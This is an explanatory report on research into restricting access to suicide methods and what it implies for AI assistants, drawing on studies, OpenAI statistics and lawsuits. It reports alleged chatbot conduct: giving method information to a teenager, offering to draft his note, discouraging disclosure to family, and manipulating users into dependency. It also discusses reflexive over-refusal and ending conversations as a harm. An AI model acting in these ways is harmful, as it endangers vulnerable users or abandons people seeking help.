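# What research on restricting access to suicide methods implies for AI assistants

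## Means restriction and the requests in question

Means restriction, also called means safety, involves making a method of suicide unavailable, less dangerous or slower to reach. It changes a person's surroundings rather than their state of mind. For example, a government might ban a dangerous product, a city might fence a bridge, or a family might lock the medicine cabinet. Suicide prevention researchers count it among the most effective measures for a whole population, largely because many people who find one method blocked do not turn to another.

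AI assistants are now part of the surroundings of people at risk of suicide. People ask assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for help with wills, letters, medicines and travel plans, and a small share of them are thinking of ending their lives. An assistant can help, decline, ask a question first or point to a helpline. The evidence about fences and packaging may be relevant to that choice, but how it applies depends on which kind of restriction the assistant's behaviour resembles.

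Anyone in distress in the US or Canada can call or text 988 for free at any hour, and findahelpline.com lists services in other countries.

When access to a suicide method is restricted, a person may make no attempt, make one later, or use something less likely to kill, according to the systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Each of these improves the odds of survival, since many attempts are impulsive and losing a preferred method often discourages people. In its summary of the research, *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012) reports that some people look for another method but many do not, and that those who do tend to end up with one that causes fewer deaths.

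### What a restriction leaves open

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) is the newest overview of the field and combines 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies from 32 countries. It groups the studies mostly by method, but grouping them by what remains possible after access is restricted is more useful for thinking about an assistant.

When a supplier replaces poisonous household gas with a safer kind, nobody in the area can get the old product, however hard they try, and the change protects even people whom no doctor or relative had thought to worry about. Deaths from domestic gas fell in every country for which reviewers could calculate a rate. No single assistant can make information unavailable in this way. If one company's model declines to answer, the same facts may still be in search results, library books and other companies'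 models. The gas evidence therefore supports a prediction about assistants only where something becomes unavailable to everyone, which a refusal by one product does not achieve.

A bridge barrier closes one site while others stay open, which makes it a closer match to one assistant declining a request that a competitor would accept. Reviews find large reductions in deaths at the fenced sites, but it is harder to determine how many of those deaths happen elsewhere instead. The comparison suggests that a refusal could matter even though alternatives exist, provided that people do not simply switch to one. Switching is a greater concern with software than with bridges, because opening another browser tab takes seconds.

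Anyone can get round smaller medicine packs with a little trouble. After the UK limited pack sizes in 1998, hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell in most studies, while the evidence on deaths was mixed. If such a small obstacle changes what some people do, an assistant can have an effect without refusing anything. Asking a question before answering might be enough for a few people, though the effect would probably be small and hard to detect.

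Rules on farm chemicals allow a rough comparison between removing a danger and making it harder to get. One of the reviews that Steeg and colleagues draw on covered 23 studies from 15 countries and concluded that bans worked better than licensing requirements. Another found five studies of measures short of a ban. Only one was large enough to detect an effect, and it found no evidence that self-poisoning fell. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to expect a pop-up message to achieve the results seen for gas.

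### Friction

Friction means any added time, effort or interruption between an intention and an act, short of making the act impossible. A 2015 paper on a trial in Taiwan describes an example from a Hong Kong district of about 500,000 residents. Shops there locked away a household product that had been on open shelves, so customers had to ask staff for it, which may have taken 10 or 15 minutes. Deaths involving the product fell, with no clear evidence that people switched to another method, though a review of three studies of such sales rules rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Customers had to wait and also had to speak to a person. An assistant can easily impose a wait, but the result does not show which of the two mattered.

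An assistant could add friction by asking a clarifying question, answering more slowly, or giving a crisis referral, which is a message that points a person to a helpline, emergency service, clinician or trusted person. An outright refusal by a single assistant is also friction under this definition, because the user can still look elsewhere. An assistant can also remove friction, for example by finishing in a minute paperwork that used to take an afternoon.

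In means-safety counselling, clinicians help a person at risk, or the family, store dangerous items out of reach for a time. Locking items away does little, however, to change what researchers call cognitive availability, which is how readily a method comes to a person's mind and seems feasible and acceptable. Efforts to change how the media portray suicide aim to reduce it. Because assistants communicate in words, their influence may lie as much in affecting cognitive availability as in making methods harder to access.

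### Substitution, displacement and the rate ratio

A restriction can lose its benefit if people turn to a different method (method substitution) or a different place (displacement). Researchers look for substitution by counting deaths from other methods and for displacement by counting deaths at nearby sites. Of the 20 reviews in the 2025 overview, 14 examined at least one of the two. For an assistant, displacement would mean taking the same request to a rival product or a search engine, and substitution would mean changing the planned method.

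The usual measure is the incidence rate ratio (IRR), the rate of deaths after a change divided by the rate before it. If a method accounts for 100 deaths a year before the change and 77 a year after it, in a population of steady size, the IRR is 0.77, a fall of 23%. A ratio of 1 means the rate stayed the same.

It matters a great deal which deaths go into the ratio. Take an invented country with 1,000 suicides a year, 200 of them by one method, and suppose that a restriction halves those 200:

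| What happens to the 100 people the restriction stopped | All suicides per year | IRR for the method | IRR for all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None dies by another method | 900 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 60 die by another method | 960 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| All 100 die by another method | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The ratio for the method looks equally good in every row, including the one where the restriction saved nobody. Steeg and colleagues took deaths by the targeted method as their main outcome and overall suicide rates as a secondary one, so a large reduction reported in this literature often doesn't rule out that people switched to other methods. It can also be a mistake to conclude from a flat overall rate that a restriction saved nobody. A review of youth suicide prevention included six studies of firearm restrictions. Firearm suicides fell in five of them, but overall suicide rates did not. The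 reviewers thought this might be because few young people in those countries died by firearm in the first place, so even a real saving would barely change the total.

Most of this evidence comes from natural experiments, in which researchers compare outcomes before and after a change that was made for other reasons or without random assignment. Deaths may already have been falling for unrelated reasons, and the better studies account for the earlier trend. The 2025 overview rated 12 of its 20 reviews as critically low in quality, usually because the reviewers had neither registered a protocol in advance nor listed the studies they excluded. These faults in the reviews lower confidence in their summaries but don't show that the restrictions failed. Apart from the research on farm chemicals, almost all the evidence comes from high-income countries.

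### Crisis-adjacent tasks

A crisis-adjacent task is a request that most people make for ordinary reasons but that a few may make as part of a suicide plan. For example, a woman caring for her father, who has dementia, asks which of his tablets she should lock away. A novelist wants help writing a character's suicide note. A nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine. A seventy-year-old man asks for a simple will and a list of accounts for his executor. Someone moving abroad wants to find a new home for their dog, and a mother facing surgery wants help drafting letters for her children to open on future birthdays.

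Any of these people could be in crisis, and the wording alone would not show it. But the research applies more directly to some requests than to others. The questions about tablets concern a possible means. The will, the dog and the birthday letters concern preparation, and the studies of gas, barriers and packs did not test what happens when preparing becomes harder. Applying means restriction to a will also requires assuming that unfinished arrangements hold some people back as a fence does.

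The carer who asks about her father's tablets is trying to practise means restriction at home. If an assistant refuses to discuss them because the subject seems dangerous, the tablets may stay in an unlocked drawer.

Someone who tells an assistant that they intend to die is giving an explicit signal, which goes beyond a crisis-adjacent request. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, separate explicit statements from implicit ones, such as a remark about being a burden on others. They also stress that risk is not binary. People move towards crisis and back, sometimes within one conversation, so the meaning of a question about a will can depend on what the user wrote half an hour before. The strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

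People in distress bring these matters to general-purpose assistants for understandable reasons. Assistants are available at any hour and seem private and nonjudgemental, while mental health care is often expensive or hard to get. Some users have never had a diagnosis or treatment. Saltz and Leibowicz infer that cutting off a conversation when the assistant could have helped may itself be a harm, which counts against reflexive refusal.

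### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimate of scale. About 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had recently announced 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people. ABC7 News based the headline *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* on that figure, but the headline describes a wider group, since a bereaved sister or a psychology student may talk about suicide at length without showing any sign of planning or intent.

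In February 2026 OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new share. If the old share still held, the number would be at least 1.35 million. The figures on teenagers that the company released in October 2026 do not help to update this estimate because they measure time spent, which averaged under 15 minutes a day according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

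The 0.15% figure is the share of users in one week whose text matched OpenAI's written criteria. No clinician interviewed them, and the figure does not show how many went on to attempt suicide or whether the conversation helped or harmed them. Some of the same people presumably return the next week and others do not, so multiplying the weekly figure would not give a yearly total. OpenAI's companion figure, 0.05% of messages, uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts as well as intent. The company gave separate estimates for possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%), but the categories overlap, so they cannot be added to get a total of users in trouble.

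Detection errors matter more than usual when what is being detected is this rare. OpenAI acknowledges that a system must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI did not publish the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who really are in crisis) for this estimate. It also warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods develop and that later measurements may not be comparable, so a higher or lower estimate next year could reflect new criteria rather than a change among users.

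ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time. That figure probably comes from a test in the same OpenAI announcement, in which the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, scored them on its desired behaviour in general, not just on crisis referrals, and cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

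The 0.15% estimate covers only explicit indicators, so it also leaves out suicidal people who make a crisis-adjacent request, such as for a will template or help finding a dog a new home, and mention nothing else. The number of such people is unknown, but far more people make these requests for ordinary reasons.

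## Three views of what an assistant should do

An assistant often cannot tell whether someone asking for a will is in crisis, so the company that makes it has to choose behaviour that suits everyone who might ask. Some psychologists and plaintiffs' lawyers want the assistant to act as a barrier by withholding help that shortens the path to an attempt. Others want it to keep talking with the person, because refusing or ending the conversation can also do harm. A third view, drawn from clinical practice, is that the assistant should help people put distance between themselves and dangerous items. These views overlap a good deal, and the psychologist who makes the clearest case for a barrier also supports much of what the others propose.

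### The assistant as a barrier

Ursula Whiteside is a clinical psychologist who runs the non-profit Now Matters Now and has had suicidal thoughts herself. The psychiatrist Allen Frances interviewed her for Psychiatric Times in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). She begins her argument by describing people in crisis as "on fire emotionally", wanting relief more than death and focused on a single way out. They struggle to remember that they have coped before, while practical details about how to act on the thoughts can feel urgent. They do not realise that they are unlikely to feel this strongly in a few days, or even a few hours.

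If Whiteside is right, an assistant that quickly answers practical questions supplies what the person is fixed on, when their judgement is worst. She concludes that because restricting access to a person's preferred method is so effective, "Chatbots must block that path, every time." Her argument requires only that a refusal delays or hinders some people long enough for the worst of the crisis to pass.

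Whiteside also describes a mother who learned that her daughter had asked a chatbot to improve her final note so that it would hurt the family less. The barrier argument could extend to such letters, although they are not a means of suicide. The difficulty of writing to the people they would leave behind may stop someone from attempting suicide, and an assistant that produces a fluent draft removes that difficulty. This extension is much more speculative than the argument about methods, because Whiteside tells the story to warn against chatbots that act as therapists and cites no study of whether help with a letter changes what people do.

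The lawsuits against AI companies set out the case for a barrier in more detail. On 26 August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The *First Amended Complaint*, which the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, alleges that ChatGPT gave the boy information about methods, offered to draft a note and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. OpenAI responded that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

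Much of the complaint concerns how OpenAI changed its written rules for ChatGPT:

| Date | What the rules told ChatGPT to do, as the complaint quotes them |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for self-harm content, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" |
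| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm; self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content |

The lawyers argue that OpenAI gave up a clear refusal in order to keep people talking. They ask the court to require refusals that users cannot get around when they ask about self-harm or suicide methods, and to require the assistant to automatically end any conversation in which those methods come up. They also want age verification, reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

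The quoted rules do not fully match this account. The lawyers describe the 2022 version as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its definition covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not obviously include a teenager saying he feels hopeless. The 2025 version still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT did what the parents allege, it broke the rule then in force, and a stricter rule would have helped only if ChatGPT had followed it.

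Some evidence suggests it might not have. The complaint cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model the boy used. It scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% when they held a longer conversation. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. These scores are for a 2024 model and do not describe current ones, but they show why Whiteside's "every time" is demanding, since a person who talks to an assistant for hours gives it many chances to fail.

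In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced suits against OpenAI based on a different theory of harm. The family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him a good life was impossible. Two other plaintiffs, who are recovering, say months of manipulation led to psychosis. The group's summary focuses on persuasion and emotional dependency and does not mention practical help. Blocking questions about methods would not prevent that kind of harm. Preventing it would require changing how the assistant talks or, as the boy's father suggests, asking whether it should talk to children at all.

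Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits that week. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states' examples of harm include assisting with suicide and failing to discourage it. A court could find that OpenAI deceived people without deciding how much an assistant should refuse, because a company can overstate the reliability of any safeguard.

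A suit filed against Google in November 2026 shows how blocking some AI tools can leave others available. According to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina allege that she used Google's AI on a school laptop to plan a possible suicide and her funeral. Her school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but she could still use the AI features in Google's search engine. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reports that the complaint describes thousands of messages with the Gemini model. Google said it was reviewing the claims and that the search tool has safeguards against self-harm.

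If the parents' account is accurate, the girl's use of the search tool resembles displacement, because she used it when two other products were closed to her. The school's monitoring software then flagged a document titled "Funeral", and the school told her parents. Her mother saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened. So the warning came from a crisis-adjacent document, and people who knew her acted on it. The same title would be much weaker evidence of suicide risk if the writer were an adult whose father had just died.

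A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In a procedural ruling, a federal judge let a separate case proceed alongside a similar one in state court (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). No ruling or settlement reported in these cases establishes that a chatbot caused a death.

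Another federal judge declined to dismiss the co-founders of Character.AI, a social chatbot start-up, from a suit against the company. Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs, says she also found their allegations about Google's assistance to the start-up sufficient. She ruled only on the allegations, before any trial of the facts. The New Indian Express reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits brought by teenagers' families.

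It will be hard to establish that an assistant caused a suicide. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the social worker Stacey Freedenthal counts 11 suicides that people had publicly linked to chatbots by December 2025, but stresses that these links do not establish causation. In one US study, about 10% of people who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional within the previous week, which does not by itself show that the professionals did anything wrong. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT, so some would die after using it even if it always behaved well. The assistant's messages are therefore better evidence of a fault than the timing of a death.

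### Staying in the conversation

Freedenthal also argues against treating suicide as off limits, which she says "only encourages secrecy and promotes stigma". She asks readers to imagine working up the nerve to tell someone, human or machine, that they want to kill themselves, and having the listener refuse to discuss it. The refusal doesn't remove the wish to die, and it can feel like rejection. The person may also learn not to bring the subject up again.

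Saltz and Leibowicz support this position with clinical practice. They say every other kind of help depends on a trusting relationship. A skilled clinician acknowledges the person's pain and gently questions distorted beliefs, for example by looking at the evidence together when someone feels like a burden. An assistant that ends the conversation can do neither, and one that agrees with everything leaves the beliefs unquestioned. An assistant that stays in the conversation therefore has to do more than keep the user engaged, which is what the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of doing.

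The primer also describes Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that trains ordinary people to ask someone who may be suicidal directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and then refer them to it. The referral comes last because someone who feels heard may be more willing to take it up. A participant in the consultation behind the primer wondered whether chatbots could play this role without being emergency services. On that model, an assistant that only displays a crisis number skips the asking and persuading that are meant to come first.

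Companies have an interest in this argument, since it favours longer conversations with their products. Partnership on AI has industry members, and it prepared the primer for a workshop it held at OpenAI's offices. But Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that agreeable models may validate harmful thoughts and that guardrails weaken over long exchanges. They base their case against abrupt endings on what good care looks like between people, and they offer no trial showing that an assistant that keeps talking prevents deaths.

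Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue that the law may push companies the other way. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an opinion piece for Transformer, they point out that no company can prevent every suicide among its users. If a court may hold the company responsible for any conversation later linked to a death, its safest course is to treat all distress alike, by suggesting a helpline at the first sad remark or closing the conversation. Some people will feel ashamed or frustrated, especially if they already know about the helpline and came for something else. The company also has less reason to develop better ways of recognising and helping people at risk, since every attempt could lead to a lawsuit.

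Miers and Yeh think lawmakers should consider shielding companies from some of this liability, and they criticise a California law requiring crisis protocols and a New York bill that would bar chatbots from discussions suited to licensed professionals. They draw a comparison with Section 230, the US law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post, which Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* develops. Before that law, a court decision had left platforms that moderated posts more exposed to liability than platforms that did nothing. Techdirt argues that Section 230 removed this disadvantage, and that a shield for chatbots would do the same for companies that try to support people in distress.

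Section 230 mainly concerns words that users write, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, which weakens the comparison. Low legal risk doesn't guarantee careful behaviour either. Before the parents sued, OpenAI had already made the rule changes they complain about. On the day they filed, it published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. The timing doesn't prove the suit prompted the post, but Frances, who says he does not trust OpenAI at all, expects lawsuits to be one of the few pressures that work on it.

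Much depends on what courts penalise. If they hold companies responsible for any supportive conversation that came before a death, Miers and Yeh are probably right about the result. If they penalise specific failures, such as giving method instructions to someone who has disclosed a plan, a company could reduce its risk by fixing those failures and would have less reason to avoid the subject altogether.

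The evidence that people benefit from these conversations is suggestive but weak. Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 said that it had helped them avoid suicide. Freedenthal adds that they said this without being asked about suicide, which makes their reports harder to dismiss. Techdirt concedes that the data are several years old and rest on self-report. Such a survey also cannot include anyone who died. It gives a reason to think that closing every such conversation would deprive some people of help, but not a way to compare that loss with the harm alleged in the lawsuits.

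### Helping people create distance

Clinicians who treat suicidal patients often work with them to write a safety plan. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the plan as a list of warning signs, ways of coping, people who can help and emergency contacts, along with steps to make the means of an attempt harder to reach. They point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

No distinct group opposes this approach. Whiteside belongs to a coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience that urged AI developers to draw on established prevention methods, including safety planning. Freedenthal recommends safety plans and reduced access to lethal means, and would like models to learn to help create such plans. Applying the practice to a general-purpose assistant is still mostly an extrapolation from what clinicians do.

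Suppose a man tells an assistant one evening that his suicidal thoughts have come back and that he doesn't trust himself with something in the house. The assistant could ask whether someone he trusts could keep the item for a while, help him write a message asking his brother to collect it that night, and suggest that he stay with a neighbour until his brother arrives. It could also give him the crisis line. It doesn't need to discuss what the item could do. The carer who wants to know which of her father's tablets to lock away needs similar help, although she isn't the person at risk.

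The best argument for this course is that it comes closest to what means restriction has always involved. Once the man's brother has taken the item away, the man can't get it back by opening another app. Because he chose the obstacle himself, he has less reason to resent it or hide his thoughts next time. Mistakes also do little harm, since suggesting locked storage to someone who was never in danger is ordinary household safety advice.

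However, an assistant can't easily do some of the things that make a safety plan work. A clinician has a duty of care, may know the patient's history and can ask at the next appointment whether the plan is still in place. An assistant generally can't check whether the plan was carried out. A conversation about what to remove can also drift into one about which things are most dangerous, so the assistant has to keep it general and focus on storage. When someone asks for a will or a farewell letter, there is nothing to lock away, and the assistant still has to decide whether to help write it.

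### Where they agree and what divides them

Nobody making these arguments defends giving method instructions to a person at risk. Such instructions would defeat the purpose of a safety plan, which aims to put the means out of reach. Whiteside describes refusal as the minimum. Freedenthal would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if it can be trained not to assist with suicide, encourage it or coach people in it. Miers and Yeh defend supportive conversation and accept that people in acute crisis may need crisis lines and traditional care.

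They differ more over what should happen after a refusal. Whiteside would have the assistant judge how urgent the situation is and, in an acute crisis, offer to help the person through "the next 10 minutes" while connecting them to 988. She also wants it to repeat that it is a machine and guide the person towards other people. The lawyers in the 2025 case ask for the conversation to end automatically. An assistant can refuse to give a fact and still keep talking, which removes much of the conflict between withholding information and continuing the conversation.

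What remains concerns requests that are not about methods at all, and people whose risk the assistant has not recognised. How an assistant should treat them depends on five questions:

1. Do people substitute? A refusal achieves little if most people take the question straight to another assistant, and locking something away achieves little if they turn to another method.

2. Does delay explain the effect of means restriction? Whiteside's argument relies on intense crises passing quickly. But restrictions might work mainly because people have a strong preference for one method, or because the alternatives are less deadly. In that case, an extra few minutes in a chat would matter much less than moving a dangerous item out of the house.

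3. Does information work like a physical means? A family can take an object away and bring it back later, but nobody can take back a fact that someone has learned. Information is also easy to copy and may already be familiar. On the other hand, a conversation could increase a method's cognitive availability.

4. Can an assistant recognise a crisis? A rule against giving instructions to people at risk is only as good as the assistant's ability to identify them. If it usually can't, it must either refuse many nurses and novelists or answer some people who are in danger. Advice about safe storage depends less on getting this right.

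5. What does friction do to help-seeking? An extra question or a helpline message might give someone time to reconsider and a person to call. It might also convince them that honesty gets them shut out, so that next time they ask only for the will template and leave out the reason.

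## Domestic gas and medicine packs

Two changes in Britain let researchers test nationally whether people switch suicide methods when one is blocked. From the late 1950s, gas suppliers gradually stopped piping poisonous gas into homes, and in 1998 the government limited the size of painkiller packs.

### Britain's gas supply

In the 1950s, British homes used poisonous gas made from coal for cooking and heating. Suppliers gradually removed the poison and then switched to natural gas, which does not contain it. They did this for commercial reasons, so the change is a natural experiment.

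Some of the best-known work on domestic gas and suicide comes from criminologists. Critics of burglar alarms and similar measures argued that a frustrated thief would just commit some other crime, an effect called displacement. Suicide looked like a hard test of that objection because the motive is strong. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths at the start and almost none at the end. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that blocking an opportunity does not lead to displacement even when the motive is strong, and that nobody had shown this so clearly before.

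A fall of that size would be very hard to explain if everyone had switched, but it leaves room for some people to have done so. The psychologist David Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives the pair's counts for a longer period. In 1958 gas accounted for 2,637 of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales, and in 1977 for 8 of 3,944. Over the same years suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. How much of the benefit that rise cancelled depends heavily on the years one compares:

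| Period | Fall in annual gas suicides | Rise in annual suicides by other methods | Rise as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 to 1977 | 2,629 | 1,275 | 48% |
| 1963 to 1977 | about 2,280 | about 510 | about 22% |
| 1963 to 1975 | about 2,290 | about 265 | about 12% |

The rows from 1963 onward are approximate because they use the rounded 40% share. The last column would equal the amount of substitution only if suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level, and the early figures suggest they would not have. Between 1958 and 1963, suicides by other methods rose by roughly 770, while gas suicides fell by only about 350. Even if everyone who no longer died by gas had died by another method instead, more than half of that increase would still have had another cause.

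The psychiatrist Norman Kreitman had already found signs of substitution in *The coal gas story* (1976), which analysed suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell markedly in both sexes and every age group as the gas supply became less poisonous. Kreitman considered whether a new international classification of causes of death had distorted the figures, and examined accidental deaths and non-fatal self-harm with gas. He judged that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have produced such a fall, and that a simple causal explanation was likely. But suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups, and in certain groups the increase seemed to compensate for the fall in gas deaths. Clarke and Mayhew's claim of no displacement is therefore stronger than Kreitman's results support.

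Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel later re-analysed data from 1950 to 1975 in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*. They found that a rise in fatal overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths among women and younger men. Among older men, overdoses rose modestly. The researchers saw no immediate increase in other methods. A rise concentrated in one alternative suggests switching more than a rise across all methods would. But people's access to psychiatric medicines was also growing in those years, and overdoses might have increased for that reason alone.

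### What would have happened anyway

To measure substitution properly, researchers would need to know how many people would have died by other methods had the gas stayed poisonous. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, used unemployment as a guide. Between 1962 and 1971, UK unemployment rose while the suicide rate fell, contrary to earlier British experience and recent trends in other developed countries. They proposed that the change in the gas supply explained this. Suicides by methods other than gas followed unemployment closely, with a correlation of 0.88 for 1955 to 1980 and 0.70 for 1964 to 1974, where 1 would be a perfect match.

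The correlations are too weak to show that a worsening job market would have raised suicides by other methods anyway, so the rise in those suicides may still be evidence that people switched from gas. Two series that both rise over the same years will correlate whether or not one drives the other, and switching from gas would have raised the count for other methods in those years. The lower correlation covers the main years of the changeover. A correlation of 0.70 means that unemployment statistically accounts for about half of the variation in non-gas suicides, so switching could explain much of the rest. Kreitman and Platt thought the relation between unemployment and suicide was complex and probably largely indirect.

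In England and Wales, probably only a minority of the people whom the change stopped from using gas switched to another method. The counts from 1963 onwards suggest that roughly an eighth to a fifth did. Attributing the entire rise in suicides by other methods since 1958 to the gas change would put the share at nearly half. Nobody can determine the true share without knowing the underlying trend, but even if nearly half switched, there would still have been more than 1,300 fewer suicides a year by 1977.

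### Other countries that changed their gas

Gas suicides almost disappeared in Scotland and the Netherlands, yet Scotland's overall suicide rate changed little and the Dutch rate rose. This suggests that removing a common method does not reliably lower the total. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a 2021 review of poison restrictions, reports an incidence rate ratio for all other methods of 1.57 in Scotland and 1.66 in the Netherlands, compared with 1.28 in England and Wales.

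Clarke and Mayhew took up the two countries in a second paper, which Lester describes. They argued that suicide was already becoming more common in both, so that the rising trend hid the saving. As a test, they treated a rise in other kinds of poisoning as a sign of switching and a rise in every other method as a sign of a general trend. They favoured the general trend but could not exclude switching. Rates from the 2021 review show how much each explanation could account for:

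| Country and period | Change in gas suicides per 100,000 people a year | Change in suicides by all other methods per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | −0.6 | +5.9 |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | −1.9 | −2.2 |

In the Netherlands, suicides by other methods rose about two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell, and in Belgium nearly ten times as much. Even if everyone prevented from using gas had switched to another method, that would explain only a fraction of those increases, so Clarke and Mayhew were right that something else contributed. Scotland is less clear because the two changes are close enough in size that switching could account for the whole rise. If it did, it cancelled about three-quarters of the benefit. Lester's own re-analyses found nearly the opposite,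 with evidence of switching in the Netherlands and none apparent in Scotland. Researchers can evidently reach different answers for the same country depending on the trend they assume.

Lester also found no sign of switching to other methods in Switzerland or Northern Ireland. In Japan, suicides by other methods rose more slowly as the gas changed than they had before, which one would not expect if people were switching to them.

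The pattern was different in the United States, where suicides by one other method rose as gas suicides fell in the 1950s (Lester, 1990, *The effects of detoxification of domestic gas on suicide*). Men, but not women, appeared to switch to that method. It was also becoming more widely available that decade, so some men might have turned to it even if the gas had stayed the same. The 2021 review reports an IRR of 0.99 for all other methods combined in the United States, which shows how a flat national figure can conceal an increase in one method among one sex.

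Other researchers have also found substitution within particular groups. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* lists six such studies, each of which found it among men, women or the young, not in the population as a whole. Some of these results may be due to chance, since dividing a population into enough groups will eventually produce a rise in one of them. But they make it unsafe to assume that the average effect applies to everyone. A restriction might, for example, help older men a great deal and younger men less.

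Comparing several countries reduces the risk of reading too much into one. The 2021 review compared 29 restrictions on gases, farm chemicals and medicines. If each death prevented by one method had led to a death by another, plotting the two changes against each other would give a slope of −1. The reviewers found a slope of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. This is evidence against complete or nearly complete substitution, although the comparison does not account for trends in each country before its restriction. The reviewers also found that increases in other methods clustered around gas changes and the years 1960 to 1975. They attributed this to historical trends, such as the spread of cars and psychiatric medicines, but it would also be consistent with people switching more readily when the method they lose is gas.

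Substitution might also depend on how thorough a restriction is. When Lester tallied his own work, he found clear evidence of people switching methods in only two of 12 studies of gases and medicines, but in 12 of 19 analyses of firearms. One of his explanations was that the firearm studies mostly compared places where guns were fairly common with places where they were more common. None tested what happens when guns become very hard to get. If he is right, the good results for gas may not carry over to restrictions that people can easily get around.

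### Smaller packs of painkillers

Paracetamol, called acetaminophen in North America, is a cheap painkiller sold without a prescription. In September 1998 the UK limited pack sizes, with a lower limit for supermarkets and other ordinary shops than for pharmacies. Retailers also voluntarily agreed to limit how much they would sell in one purchase. Many people interviewed in hospital after overdoses had told researchers that they acted on impulse with medicine already at home, and smaller packs would reduce the amount kept there.

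A simple comparison of deaths before and after 1998 would be misleading if the number was already changing. An interrupted time series deals with this by using the earlier trend. Researchers fit a straight line to the figures before the change, extend it into the later period and compare it with what actually happened. The usual model is:

deaths = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × after + *d* × time since the change

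Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the earlier trend. The term "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so *c* measures a sudden step up or down. The last term is 0 until the change and then counts upwards, so *d* shows whether the trend became steeper or flatter. Researchers also have to correct for the tendency of neighbouring figures to be similar, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The method accounts well for a steady trend, but it can't separate the effect of a new law from the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time.

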